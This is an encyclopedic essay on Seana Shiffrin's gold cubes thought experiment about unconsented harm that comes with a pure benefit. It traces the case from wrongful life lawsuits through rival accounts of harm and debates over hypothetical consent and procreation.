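# Shiffrin's gold cubes case: unconsented harm that comes with a benefit

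## The gold cubes case and the argument it was built for

The gold cubes case is a thought experiment in moral and legal philosophy. A rich man flies over a neighbouring island and drops cubes of gold for its people, who are already comfortably off. One cube breaks a man's arm but also makes him a multimillionaire. Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher of law, invented the case for her article *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, published in *Legal Theory* in 1999. Most of the later discussion concerns whether it is wrong to have children, and some philosophers have taken the case much further in that direction than Shiffrin does. She started from a question about lawsuits. Suppose a child has a painful condition, could not have existed without it, and still has a life worth living. Can that child claim damages from the people responsible for the child's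 existence?

### Lawsuits over having been born

Lawyers call this a wrongful life suit. The child seeks damages for burdens that come from having been created. The defendant is usually a doctor or a laboratory that failed to warn the parents of a genetic risk or tested for it incorrectly. Parents can often bring their own suit, called a wrongful birth claim, but they recover costs only until the child comes of age, while the child can sue for the expenses of a lifetime. *The Impact of Post-Dobbs Abortion Bans on Prenatal Tort Claims*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, takes this point from Shiffrin's article.

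Three US states allowed such suits when Shiffrin wrote: California, Washington and New Jersey, whose supreme courts had accepted them between 1982 and 1984. By March 2023 there were four. *State Survey of Prenatal Tort Claims* (2024), the table that accompanies the Michigan note, adds Rhode Island because of a trial court's ruling in 2016. It lists 37 states that bar the claim, a few with an exception for gross negligence, and shows no law on the point in the other nine. Older counts also reach four, but they include Maine and miss Rhode Island. The confusion over Maine probably comes from the wording of its statute. Under the Maine Legislature's *Wrongful birth; wrongful life*, the birth of a healthy child is no legal injury, and a reader could easily infer that a child with a disability may sue. The survey treats the statute as a bar.

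Most courts refuse the claim because negligence law requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The child in the California case, who had hereditary deafness, could not show this, because her parents would have had a different child or none if the condition had been correctly diagnosed in the family. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is the difficulty of explaining how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. Derek Parfit, who did most to make the problem famous, imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby and gives it a bad start in life. It seems plain that she should have waited, but then a different egg would have produced a different child, and the child she has would never have lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*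 finds the same reasoning behind the courts' refusals.

A recent English case fits Shiffrin's question almost exactly. English law does not let a child sue on the ground that her mother, with competent advice, would have ended the pregnancy. But UK Human Rights Blog's *“Wrongful Life” Revisited* (2021) reports that in 2020 the High Court held that Evie Toombes could sue over advice her mother's doctor gave before conception. Toombes has spina bifida. She competes as a rider, writes books and campaigns on hidden disabilities, and nobody in court suggested that her life was not worth living. NHS Resolution's *Case of Note* describes the 2021 trial, which Toombes won. The judge found that her mother had left the consultation believing that a healthy diet made folic acid supplements unnecessary. With proper advice, her mother would have taken the supplements, put off conceiving for some weeks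 and had a genetically different child, very probably a healthy one.

It is hard to say what Toombes was compensated for. Compensation normally returns a victim to where she was before the act, or brings her up to where she would have been without it, but without it Toombes would not have existed. Jeff McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, a draft paper on the case, calls her the accidental beneficiary of the doctor's negligence. McMahan can explain why the doctor acted wrongly. When someone is going to exist anyway, he argues, there is a moral reason to ensure that it is the better-off of two possible people. But that principle does not explain why the doctor owes money to Toombes in particular. Oddly, the defence argued that her mother was probably already pregnant at the time of the appointment. If so, as McMahan points out, supplements might still have spared Toombes herself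 the condition, and her complaint would have been much more ordinary.

### Feinberg's rescuer

Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher whose work on harm Shiffrin was answering, argued that someone in Toombes's position has no claim. In his example, a rescuer breaks a drowning person's arm while pulling them out of the water. Feinberg thought it would be absurd to make the rescuer pay, because the benefit of the rescue outweighs the broken arm, so the break is not a genuine harm. Likewise, the benefit of having a life worth living outweighs the burdens of that life. On this reasoning, only a child whose life is not worth living could have a case.

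Shiffrin accepts Feinberg's conclusion about the rescuer but objects that creating a child is a different sort of act from rescuing someone. The rescuer inflicts a smaller harm to prevent a larger one, death. Before conception there is nobody to be in danger, so creating a person cannot save that person from anything. If life is good for the child, it is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that does not consist in removing or preventing a harm. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a handout from a 2012 course in the philosophy of law, her argument would presumably fail if people existed before their conception and had an interest in being conceived.

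Whether something counts as a pure benefit depends on the condition of the person who gets it. A meal relieves a starving man of a harm but is at most a pure benefit to someone who has just had lunch. The MIT handout gives two examples with the same injury but different purposes. Burning a man's arm without his consent seems permissible if that is the way to keep his face from burning, but much less clearly so if the purpose is to make his face extraordinarily handsome.

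Feinberg's rescue example therefore leaves the question about the child open. Shiffrin needed a case with a similar injury and an undeniable gain that was not a rescue from anything.

### Wealthy and Unlucky

She calls the rich man Wealthy and the injured man Unlucky. Wealthy lives on an island and is looking for a project, perhaps out of boredom, selfishness or benevolence. He decides to give part of his fortune to the people of the next island, who are comfortably off but would still benefit from extra money. Because of old tensions between the two governments, neither Wealthy nor his agents may visit, and he cannot communicate with the islanders. So he makes a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, and drops them from his plane near passers-by. He takes care to avoid hitting anyone, but knows that he might. Most of the islanders are delighted. One cube hits Unlucky and breaks his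 arm. If it had missed him, it would have landed at somebody else's feet.

Unlucky agrees that he is better off overall despite his broken arm. But he is unsure whether he would have consented to the risk if Wealthy had been able to ask him, and he thinks his hesitation would have been reasonable.

Each contrived detail of the case serves a purpose. The islanders are comfortably off so that the gold will be a pure benefit; if they were hungry, Wealthy would be something of a rescuer himself. The sum is enormous so that nobody can attribute the verdict to the gift being too small. The MIT handout mentions the view that money and bodily injury are so different in kind that there may be no fact about whether someone who receives both has gained on balance. Shiffrin stipulates that Unlucky has gained and that he admits it, so if Wealthy still owes him something, it cannot be because he ended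 up worse off overall.

Wealthy is barred from visiting or sending messages, so no one can object that he should have sent a courier or a letter asking who wanted to take part. This also puts him in the same position as parents, who cannot ask a child in advance. He also aims carefully. If he were careless, ordinary negligence would explain what he owes, and we could learn nothing from the case about harm that comes with a benefit.

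Shiffrin stipulates, in a detail that is easy to overlook, that Unlucky would have received no gold if the cube had missed him. If a near miss would have left the gold at his feet, he could say that he should have had both the $5 million and a sound arm, and anyone who measures harm by comparison would agree that the impact left him worse off than he might have been. Instead, his alternatives are gold with a broken arm or no gold, just as the alternatives for the child in a wrongful life suit are life with the condition or no life. Both benefit from the event they complain about. If Unlucky still has a good claim, then benefiting from an event does not by itself defeat a claim about it. Toombes's victory was so puzzling because it came despite such a benefit.

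### What Wealthy owes

Shiffrin thinks Unlucky has a good claim. Wealthy owes him an apology and the cost of repairing the arm, whereas Feinberg's rescuer owes the swimmer neither. She may well say she is sorry about his arm, but she would be expressing sympathy, and he would be behaving badly if he sent her the hospital bill.

Unlucky and the rescued man both have a broken arm and are both better off on balance, so the net result cannot explain why Unlucky may seek damages and the rescued man may not. Shiffrin's explanation is that the rescuer was averting a greater harm and Wealthy was not. This rests on an account of harm under which a broken arm remains a harm whatever benefits come with it. She also holds that Unlucky may seek damages even if the chance of hitting anyone was very low.

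Wealthy should pay for the injuries, but that leaves open whether he should have dropped the gold at all. Shiffrin separates a stronger position from a weaker one. On the stronger position, dropping the gold was wrong, and the payment is what Wealthy owes for having done it. On the weaker position, dropping the gold was wrong unless he accepted responsibility for any injuries. If he sets aside money for surgeons before he takes off and fully intends to compensate anyone he hurts, he does nothing wrong on the weaker position. The stronger position still faults him for using other people's bodies for a project that none of them needed. Shiffrin leans towards the stronger position.

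Shiffrin does not need the claim that Wealthy acted wrongly to support a lawsuit, because Unlucky gets damages either way. The weaker claim, that Wealthy owes compensation, is also much easier to believe. Many readers who would hesitate to call Wealthy a wrongdoer will readily agree that he should pay for the broken arm, so the case is better evidence for a duty to compensate than for a prohibition. The difference between that duty and a prohibition becomes very large when parents take Wealthy's place.

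### Is the compensation already in the cube?

Wealthy's obvious defence is that the cube already included compensation. Unlucky has $5 million, which is more than any broken arm costs to mend. Wealthy might say that $3.5 million was a gift and $1.5 million was compensation for the arm. On that accounting, Unlucky is asking him to pay twice.

Shiffrin answers with two cases of theft. In the first, a thief steals the cube shortly after it breaks Unlucky's arm, and Unlucky still has a claim against Wealthy for the injury. In the second, Wealthy has admitted liability and given Unlucky a suitcase of money as damages, and a thief steals the suitcase. Unlucky now has a claim only against the thief, because Wealthy has already paid what he owed. If part of the cube had been compensation, its theft would also leave Unlucky with no further claim against Wealthy. Since he still has one, the gold was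 a gift, and Wealthy owes damages for the arm separately.

Wealthy's bookkeeping also looks suspicious when Unlucky is compared with the islanders whom the gold missed. They received $5 million each too, all of it as a gift. If Wealthy's figures were right, he would have meant to give Unlucky a gift $1.5 million smaller than everyone else's, which he plainly did not.

Shiffrin's reply works well if Wealthy thinks of the $1.5 million only after the event, but it is less decisive if he planned ahead. Suppose every cube carried an inscription saying that $1.5 million of its value was for any injury it might cause, and Unlucky read it and kept the gold. Some people will feel that Wealthy then owes nothing more, even if the gold is stolen the next morning. Others will reply that he cannot settle a claim on terms he fixed alone, before there was any injury and with no chance for the other side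 to refuse. They disagree about whether Unlucky ever accepted the bargain. But even someone who sides with Wealthy here has conceded that an injury that leaves a man richer still calls for payment, and Feinberg argued that it does not.

### Retellings

Other writers often tell the story from memory or trim it to a sentence, and trimming it can change what it is evidence for. In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Chad Vance defends antinatalism, the view that it is always or almost always wrong to have children. In Vance's version of the story, a helicopter drops gold bars on impoverished children, breaking their arms but making them rich. Like Shiffrin, Vance compares this case with the rescue of a drowning person to show that it is worse to injure people to give them a pure benefit than to injure them to prevent a greater harm.

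But only part of the gold that falls on impoverished children is a pure benefit. The first part feeds and houses them, which lifts them out of a harmful condition, so it counts as rescue under Shiffrin's distinction. Only the riches beyond what they need are pure benefit. By her reasoning, dropping gold from this helicopter is easier to justify than dropping it from Wealthy's plane. If readers still find it impermissible, something other than the distinction between benefit and rescue may be causing their reaction. One possible cause is that Vance mentions nothing to stop the helicopter from landing. A man who could hand the gold over but prefers to drop it on children's heads is reckless, and we can condemn him without a theory of harm. Shiffrin's case avoids both distractions because her islanders are already comfortable and she includes a travel ban.

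The MIT handout's version uses gold bricks and a hot air balloon. It keeps the point that Unlucky would have received nothing if the brick had missed him, and it stipulates that Wealthy has no other way to give the money away, but it does not mention how well off the people below are. It also raises a difficulty that applies to the original. Heavy falling objects can kill, and most people would not want to risk death for a gold brick. Exposing them to that risk looks wrong even if every brick lands harmlessly on the grass. The handout suggests that the verdict on Wealthy may become less clear if the gold could somehow never do worse than break an arm.

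The difficulty mainly affects the stronger position. If dropping the gold was wrong, the main reason may be that it could have killed someone, in which case the broken arm and the pure benefit matter less than Shiffrin supposes. The weaker position is less affected, because Unlucky wants compensation for an arm that the cube actually broke, and the risk of a death that did not happen does not explain why Wealthy should pay for that.

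## Does a larger benefit cancel a harm?

Feinberg's verdict on the rescuer is easy to accept if harm and benefit lie on a single scale. An event that leaves someone better off overall has then simply done them good, and the broken arm only makes that good smaller. Shiffrin rejects the single scale. She thinks there is a harm-benefit asymmetry, meaning that harming people, or failing to prevent harm to them, matters more than failing to give them a benefit of similar size.

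### Harm as a change for the worse

Philosophers who measure harm by comparison disagree about what to compare. On the historical account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On the counterfactual account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Nathan Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the usual formal version of the counterfactual account, on which an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. The two accounts usually agree, but they differ if a thief intercepts a cheque in the post, since the person waiting for it is no poorer than yesterday but is poorer than she would have been.

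On either account, Wealthy did not harm Unlucky overall, because Unlucky is richer than he was that morning and richer than he would have been if the cube had missed.

Shiffrin's first objection is that these accounts fail to distinguish things we judge very differently. Suppose a millionaire walks past without giving you money. You are worse off than if he had given you some, much as you would be if he had robbed you, and the counterfactual account cannot distinguish the two. The historical account avoids this problem because the millionaire leaves you no worse off than you were before. But according to MIT OpenCourseWare's handout, it cannot distinguish harming from failing to prevent harm. A man whose house burns down is worse off than he was before, whether his neighbour lit the fire or only watched it.

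In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), Shiffrin raises a further problem for the historical account. Harry is about to help a woman, and you stop him. She is in the same state as a moment ago, so on the historical account you have not harmed her. One could reply that she was better off a moment ago because she was about to be helped, but that reply relies on what would have happened next, so it turns the historical account into the counterfactual one.

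Her other objection, which the 1999 article illustrates with numbers, concerns starting points. Let x be some level of well-being. A falls from x+2 to x+1, while B rises from x−4 to x−3. On a comparative account, A has been harmed and B has benefited, yet A ends up four points above B. If harm has moral priority, we have a stronger reason to prevent A's small loss than to provide B's small gain. Shiffrin sees no reason why this should be so. If A is an athlete who has lost a little of her speed and B is a man whose constant pain has eased slightly, B is the one who needs help.

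Someone who defends the single scale could agree that B comes first, but because he is badly off, which requires no special theory of harm. That seems a fair answer to the arithmetic. But it doesn't address the gold cubes case, where the same man suffers the loss and receives the gain, and is better off overall.

A better defence of comparison does not depend on overall well-being. Matthew Hanser (2009), in *Harming and Procreating*, suggests that the counterfactual account should at least say that an act harms someone if they would have been better off *in some respect* without it. Without Wealthy's act, Unlucky would have had a sound arm, so Wealthy harmed him. The gold cubes case therefore counts against comparing overall well-being, but not against comparison in general. This defence fails for a child who could not have existed without her condition, since, as Hanser points out, a person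 has to exist to be better off in any respect.

Shiffrin discusses a similar fix that sets separate thresholds for separate parts of a life, so that a billionaire's broken leg is a harm but the loss of some of his money is not. She objects that we could set the thresholds only if we already knew which conditions were harms. Stephen Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) defends combining the two comparisons, with harm defined historically and compensation often set counterfactually. Unlucky would be owed nothing if the counterfactual measure counted the gold as well as the broken arm, so his supporters would have to apply it to the arm alone.

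### Harm as a gap between will and circumstances

Shiffrin's noncomparative account starts from conditions that are bad whatever the alternative was: broken limbs, disabilities, pain, serious losses and death. She proposes that they all open "a significant chasm or conflict" between a person's will and their experience, their life or their circumstances. We feel pain against our will, a broken arm hinders whatever we were trying to do, and death makes it impossible to do anything.

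Shiffrin does not count every frustrated wish as a harm. She is inclined to say that losing a race does not harm a runner, because the runner has willed a contest that she might lose, whereas a hurricane that wrecks her life's work does harm her. Whether a condition is a harm can also depend on a person's surroundings. Deafness is often a harm in a mostly hearing community, but it may have been a much smaller one, or none, on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both deaf and hearing people used sign language. Calling this account of harm "noncomparative" only means that we need not ask how the person fared before or would otherwise have fared.

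The account also explains why a man may choose a broken arm for money when nobody else may choose it for him. If he accepts $5 million for it, the injury is part of his own plan, and there is less distance between his will and what happens to him. Unlucky has the same fracture and the same money, but the plan was Wealthy's. The MIT handout raises the question of whether this makes it impossible to harm oneself voluntarily. It doesn't have to, because someone can choose the bargain and still find later that the pain is alien to anything he wants.

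Shiffrin takes a parallel example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Some people would sacrifice their health to build a religious monument, and they may reasonably spend their own resources on stone and go short of food. A donor may equally reasonably send food, even knowing that they would rather have help with the monument, and violates no right by declining to pay for stone. The best explanation seems to be that other people's harms give us reasons that their projects do not, or not to the same degree.

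Shiffrin says that her main argument needs only the asymmetry, not this account of what harm is. This is sensible, because the idea of a chasm between will and circumstances is rather vague, and many readers who find it unhelpful will still think that Wealthy owes something for the broken arm.

### Twenty IQ points and a billion dollars

A doctor may break an unconscious patient's arm if that is the only way to save the patient's life. Shiffrin thinks the doctor may not break it to give the patient twenty more IQ points, although many people would call that a good trade. In the 2012 article, she adds that a patient who was later delighted with such a benefit could still complain of the injury and demand compensation, while a patient whose life the doctor had saved could not.

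Prompted by the philosopher Frances Kamm, Shiffrin also considers a patient who already has the extra ability and is about to lose it. Breaking the patient's arm to preserve the ability would also be wrong, unless the patient identifies with it so strongly that losing it would itself be a harm, or has left some evidence of wanting the operation. Earlier surgery of the same kind might be such evidence.

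These verdicts are persuasive, but the medical setting makes them more so. We expect doctors to treat illness, so a doctor who breaks a sleeping patient's bone to improve them also oversteps a professional role.

Shiffrin thinks that Wealthy's duty would be unchanged if the cube were worth a billion dollars. She is surely right about compensation, since Unlucky's surgical bill is the same and a larger gift does not count as paying it. But it is much less obvious that the cube's value makes no difference to whether Wealthy may take the risk in the first place. Shiffrin also describes a weaker asymmetry that would let the size of the benefit matter. On one version, a benefit can justify an injury only if it is larger than the harm whose prevention would justify the same injury. On another, harming someone to provide a benefit requires a good motive and a willingness to pay for the damage. Either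 version would preserve Unlucky's claim to compensation while permitting some of Wealthy's flights.

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Elizabeth Harman (2004) separates two meanings of "outweigh". Benefits can outweigh harms in the sense that the person is better off overall, without outweighing them in the sense of making it permissible to cause them. Her example is a man whom the Nazis imprisoned in a concentration camp. The experience deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall, and he does not wish that it had never happened, but the Nazis still wronged him. Harman argues that this isn't explained by their malice or their ignorance of how things would turn out, since imprisoning him would have been just as impermissible if they had foreseen the result and meant to improve his life. Her argument is convincing, but she grants that it is harder for benefits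 to justify harms as terrible as his. The example therefore shows that a net gain does not always justify a harm, but leaves open whether an enormous gain could justify a modest harm such as a broken arm.

### One scale with heavier losses

The MIT handout offers a way to keep harms and benefits on a single scale and still respect the asymmetry between them. Zero is the person's present position, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. This gives the S-shaped curve familiar from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on how people choose. If losses count triple, a harm of 10 needs a benefit worth more than 30 to outweigh it. We would then be right to hesitate over small benefits, and we wouldn't need a separate category of harm.

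The billion-dollar cube does not refute this proposal. If each extra dollar adds less than the last, a billion dollars may be worth only slightly more to a comfortable islander than five million. A better test is to suppose that Unlucky gives his broken arm triple weight and still comes out ahead. If harms and benefits belong on a single scale, he then has no complaint against Wealthy. Shiffrin thinks he can still hold Wealthy liable for the hospital bill, and most people will probably agree with her.

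The curve is also open to her objection about starting points, as conceded in the handout. B has been at x−4 for so long that it is his zero point, so relieving his pain counts as a gain, while A's lost speed gets the extra weight given to losses. The handout also includes the question of whether this is an objection or simply a fact about our psychology. The same question applies to Shiffrin's argument. Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. If our reaction to Wealthy is another effect of description, it is poor evidence about what he owes. Shiffrin has a partial answer, since a bone is broken or whole however anyone describes it. But in borderline cases, where we must decide whether some good is a pure benefit or relief from a harm, the description may affect our judgment.

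### Half a tonne of gold

The handout's other suggestion was that we condemn Wealthy because he might kill someone. The weight of the cubes makes this risk greater than it sounds. Gold cost about $280 a troy ounce in 1999, so $5 million bought nearly 18,000 ounces, or roughly 555 kilograms. A cube of that weight is about 31 centimetres on each side and heavier than a concert grand piano. The hundred cubes weigh about 55 tonnes in total, so Wealthy would need a freight aircraft to carry them. The billion-dollar cube would weigh about 111 tonnes and be as tall as a man.

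A direct hit from a cube that heavy would do far more than break someone's arm. Most readers presumably picture something the size of a paperweight, so the cube's true weight doesn't affect their judgment of the case, though even a paperweight can kill when it falls from a plane.

To remove the risk of a worse injury, suppose that Wealthy drops light parcels of banknotes that can never do more than fracture a forearm, and one fractures Unlucky's. Unlucky still seems entitled to his medical costs, but it is now much less clear that Wealthy was wrong to make the drop. If the chance of a fracture were one in ten thousand and Wealthy had set money aside to cover it, many people would think he had done nothing wrong.

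The case of the unconscious patient does not establish the stricter verdict, even though the doctor controls the injury and we can stipulate that the patient is in no danger of dying. The doctor breaks the arm on purpose, whereas Wealthy is trying not to hit anyone. Using someone's injury as a means may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to a side effect, so the hospital case cannot show that imposing a small risk of an accidental fracture is also wrong.

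### Other accounts of harm

Harman also defends an account of harm close to Shiffrin's. On her account, an action harms someone if it causes pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if the person would not have existed without the action. She compares the person's state with the healthy state of a member of the species, whether or not this particular person could ever have reached it. A surgeon who removes an appendix therefore harms the patient, but permissibly, to prevent something worse. Shiffrin replies that many harms do not affect health, and doubts that the account captures what is harmful about rape.

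Hanser objects to both Shiffrin and Harman with the case of an eye operation. A surgeon improves a patient's vision from 20/250 to 20/200, which is still poor. If poor vision is a harm, and causing a harm is enough for harming, then the surgeon has harmed the patient, which is absurd. Shiffrin and Harman might reply that the surgeon inflicted a small harm to prevent a larger one, but Hanser thinks that this describes a different case, such as a drug that cures paralysis but leaves the patient shortsighted. The eye surgeon has only made bad sight less bad. To see that this is no harm, we have to ask how well the patient would have seen without the operation, so we still need a comparison.

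The objection is good, but it does not apply to Unlucky, whose arm would have been fine if the gold cube had missed. Hanser's own view is that harms typically consist in losing basic goods such as sight, and Unlucky has lost the use of an arm. The objection does weaken the later step of the argument, about procreation, because a child born without sight has not lost anything, and never existing would not have given the child better or worse eyesight.

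David Boonin defends the counterfactual account and accepts the unpopular conclusion he draws from it, that a woman does nothing wrong by conceiving a blind child when a two-month delay would have given her a different, sighted one. He finds some consequences of rival accounts even harder to believe, and Molly Gardner (2019) lists some of these in *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument*. One is that every act of conception harms the child. Another is that a doctor wrongfully harms a blind man by giving him forty years of sight, after which he goes blind again.

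Gardner proposes that a condition is a harm if the person would be better off, in that respect, existing without it. Without the new, dim vision, the eye patient would have had no operation and would have been totally blind, so the dim vision is not a harm. The blind child would have been better off sighted, so her blindness is a harm. Gardner adds that Boonin must also accept awkward consequences. If a gunman puts a man in hospital for two weeks while a second gunman stands by to inflict exactly the same wound, the counterfactual account implies that the first gunman did not harm him.

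Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, replies that Gardner's test counts too many things as harm. We would all be better off immortal, or with X-ray vision, so on her test all parents harm their children by conceiving them. If harming someone takes so little, he sees no reason for anyone to resent it. He makes a concession about the gunman that matters for Unlucky. He accepts that an act can put someone in a "harmed state", and can wrong them, without harming them in the counterfactual sense. A policeman who steals $5,000 from your car instead of doing $8,000 of damage to it has saved you $3,000 but has still wronged you.

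So someone who accepts Boonin's definition, and denies that Wealthy harmed Unlucky, can still hold that Wealthy wronged him and should pay. That person needs a reason why the rescuer was entitled to break an arm and Wealthy was not. Shiffrin's distinction between preventing harm and conferring pure benefits is one possible reason.

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley argues that every existing account of harm fails and that moral philosophers should drop the concept. Shiffrin's argument about Wealthy could stand without it, because we can say that breaking a man's arm calls for compensation, and that a gift of gold does not provide it, without using the word "harm". The concept would be harder to do without if the injury were the ordinary troubles of a life rather than a broken arm, because we would then need a principle for deciding which troubles call for compensation.

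## Can consent be presumed when no one can be asked?

Hypothetical consent, the consent a person would have given if asked, may be a simpler explanation of why the rescuer is allowed to break an arm and Wealthy is not. The drowning man would have agreed to the injury, while Unlucky might have refused. If this explains the difference, Shiffrin does not need an asymmetry between harm and benefit. We could keep both on one scale and require only that the injured person would have said yes.

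Wealthy can also defend himself by appealing to presumed consent. Most people would accept a broken arm that mends in a couple of months in exchange for $5 million, which can last a lifetime, so perhaps he may presume that Unlucky would have accepted too. Parents can defend procreation in much the same way, since most people seem glad to be alive.

### Why we presume consent to a rescue

Shiffrin thinks the simpler explanation gets the order of explanation backwards. The rescuer usually knows nothing about the swimmer. Because he is about to die, she presumes that he consents unless she has evidence against it. When an injury would bring a stranger a pure benefit, we presume that he does not consent unless we have evidence that he does. Our judgments about what people would consent to therefore already depend on the asymmetry.

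She also holds that the difference remains when consent is equally likely in both cases. Suppose that 95 in 100 drowning swimmers would accept a broken arm to be rescued, the others having gone into the water to die, and that 95 in 100 islanders would accept one for the gold. The rescuer still seems entitled to act without asking, but Wealthy does not. Shiffrin doubts that we know what standard Wealthy would have to meet: whether Unlucky's consent must be certain, or only likely, or whether it must be irrational for him to refuse.

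Someone who prefers the simpler explanation could reply that the two mistakes are not equally bad. If the rescuer wrongly holds back, a man who wanted to live dies, whereas if Wealthy wrongly holds back, a comfortable islander misses a windfall. With equal odds, it makes sense to act in the first situation and wait in the second, and a single scale is enough to explain why, because death is a far greater loss than a missed windfall. To answer this, Shiffrin would need a pure benefit as important as the swimmer's life. Life itself is the obvious candidate, but parents can't use the reply to justify having a child, because if they wrongly hold back, nobody has missed anything.

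### Shiffrin's four factors

Shiffrin gives four factors that weaken the presumption of consent when people have children. No great harm occurs if they don't have a child. If they do, the harm may be severe. The child cannot escape the life they impose without great loss, since the only way out is death. And the parents know nothing about the particular person who will have to live with the result, who does not yet have any values or attitude to risk.

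Wealthy does somewhat better on this list. The islanders will be fine without the gold, he knows nothing about them individually, and a falling cube could kill. But a broken arm heals, and an islander who dislikes being rich can give the money away. Usually the only one of the four points that counts against the rescuer is that she doesn't know the swimmer. Nobody thinks this makes the rescue wrong, so not knowing the individual cannot by itself defeat the presumption of consent. It becomes a serious problem only when leaving the person alone would cause no great harm.

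Vance uses a similar list but asks whether the harm is temporary or reversible instead of whether the person can escape it. A harm can be temporary but inescapable, such as a painful treatment that lasts only an hour but can't be stopped once it has begun. An ordinary life meets neither condition well, because some of its harms are permanent and nobody can leave it without serious harm.

### The sunset train

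In *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, Asheel Singh (2018) asks whether any kind of hypothetical consent could still justify having children. One kind is consent inferred from a person's own aims. Singh thinks that if Wealthy knew the islanders well enough to tell that they would probably take the risk, we might still condemn the flight but change our minds about how much he owes. Parents also know some things that bear on their future child, including their own genes and income. But siblings often want very different things, and children very often fail to live up to their parents' expectations. Singh concludes that parents cannot infer consent this way.

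Alternatively, we might infer someone's consent from what anyone should want, whatever that person actually wants. A defender of tobacco taxes can say that a smoker who doesn't want to quit would still agree to the taxes if he considered the matter reasonably. People defend compulsory schooling on similar grounds. Singh replies that in all the convincing examples the interference prevents a harm, such as illness or the disadvantages of growing up uneducated. It is plausible that teaching a child to read prevents a harm, but less plausible that teaching a child the violin does.

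To test a case of pure benefit, Singh imagines a tour group asleep on a train in a rainforest. The guide sees a magnificent sunset that will be over before he can go through the carriages waking people. Every seat and bunk is electrified, so he presses a button on his keychain that gives all the passengers a mild shock, and they wake in time to see the last of the sunset. Missing it would not have harmed them, but Singh thinks it would arguably be unreasonable, even ungrateful, of them to complain about the shock.

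He therefore concedes that we may impose trivial harms on people for a pure benefit. If the shock were strong enough to risk burning or scarring them, the guide could no longer assume they would all agree. Singh thinks parents take a similar gamble, because the harms of life are serious, long-lasting and hard to escape. If life contained only trivial harms, he adds, even many antinatalists would arguably accept procreation.

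Shiffrin can accept the concession, since she objects only to inflicting a significant level of harm. But whether someone may act then depends on how badly they will hurt people, and not only on whether they are conferring a benefit or preventing a harm. Once the degree of harm matters, it is hard to ignore the size of the benefit. If a mild shock is acceptable for a sunset, a stronger one might be acceptable for something much better, and most parents would say that a whole life is much better than a sunset. The high-voltage train case limits how much harm is acceptable for a sunset, but Singh would need a further argument to apply the same limit to every benefit.

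The passengers in the sunset case are tourists, so the guide has good evidence that they want to see the scenery. If he gave the same shock to a carriage full of nurses going home after a night shift, many would reasonably be furious. The sunset case may therefore persuade us because the guide knows something about the passengers' own aims. If so, we can learn little from it about goods that anyone should want. This doesn't undermine Singh's conclusion, since he thinks parents lack such knowledge, but it makes even his concession about trivial harms less secure.

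### Expected approval

Parents might do better to rely on what the child will think later. Daniel Pallies defends this approach in *Pessimism and Procreation*. Pallies argues that having children would often be permissible even if people were worse off for having been born, an assumption much less favourable to parents than Shiffrin's. Pallies does not argue that the assumption is true.

In Pallies's main example, you are watching a meteor shower at night and would like your father to join you, but he is ill and needs his sleep. If you wake him, his headaches and nausea will get worse, and he will sleep through a sunrise that the two of you would have enjoyed just as much. He will be worse off overall, but you know him well enough to be sure that he will be glad you woke him. Pallies thinks you may wake him, and that there would be something paternalistic about insisting that his well-being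 matters more than his own view. His future approval weakens the reason you would otherwise have had to let him sleep, even if it is not itself a reason to wake him.

Pallies sets several limits. You need good reason to expect the approval, and the suffering must be in proportion to how much your father cares. A passing whim would not justify a week-long migraine. His approval also carries little weight if he would withdraw it on learning what he went through that night, or if he approves only because he hates himself and welcomes the pain.

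Pallies argues that many parents can meet these conditions. Surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries found that most were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. Pallies also cites findings that more than 15% of American adolescents and around 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year, but thinks these figures are compatible with most people being glad to exist most of the time. People also care far more about their own lives than about a meteor shower, so their approval can offset much more suffering.

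Pallies argues that it need not be a mistake to approve of something that made you worse off. Suppose you were nearly swapped with another baby at birth, and in the other life you would have had kinder friends, more satisfying hobbies and greater achievements. Pallies predicts that most people would still not wish the swap had happened, because they are attached to the family and friends they actually have. This preference is biased, but it seems perfectly reasonable.

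Pallies agrees with Singh that parents cannot justify themselves by saying that the child *ought* to accept life's mixture of harms and benefits. They need only be justified in believing that the child *will* approve, which doesn't require knowing the child's particular aims. Benefits still matter indirectly, because it would presumably be inappropriate to approve of a life of unbroken misery.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the father to the child. You know your father, but prospective parents have to rely mainly on what most people think. They can be fully justified in expecting approval and still have a child who wishes never to have been born, and that child is not comforted by most other people's satisfaction. Wealthy was in much the same position. He could have predicted that most of the islanders would be delighted, as they were. If a high rate of expected approval is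 enough for parents, it seems to largely excuse him as well.

### Glad afterwards

The prisoner's later approval did not excuse the Nazis in the concentration camp case. Harman pairs that case with one of a woman who becomes pregnant through rape and raises the child. The woman loves the child, her life goes better than it otherwise would have, and she does not wish the rape had never happened, because then her child would not exist. The rape was still wrong. Harman thinks the woman's lack of consent is crucial to why it was wrong, but that the harm also matters. In Harman's view, the lack of consent is part of what makes the experience so awful.

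Pallies could reply that the suffering here is too terrible for approval to offset. He could also say that approval weakens only the reason not to make someone worse off, and that rape is wrong for other reasons too. But if he gives the second reply, his argument does not address Shiffrin's main complaint, which is that Wealthy injured Unlucky without his consent, not that he left him worse off.

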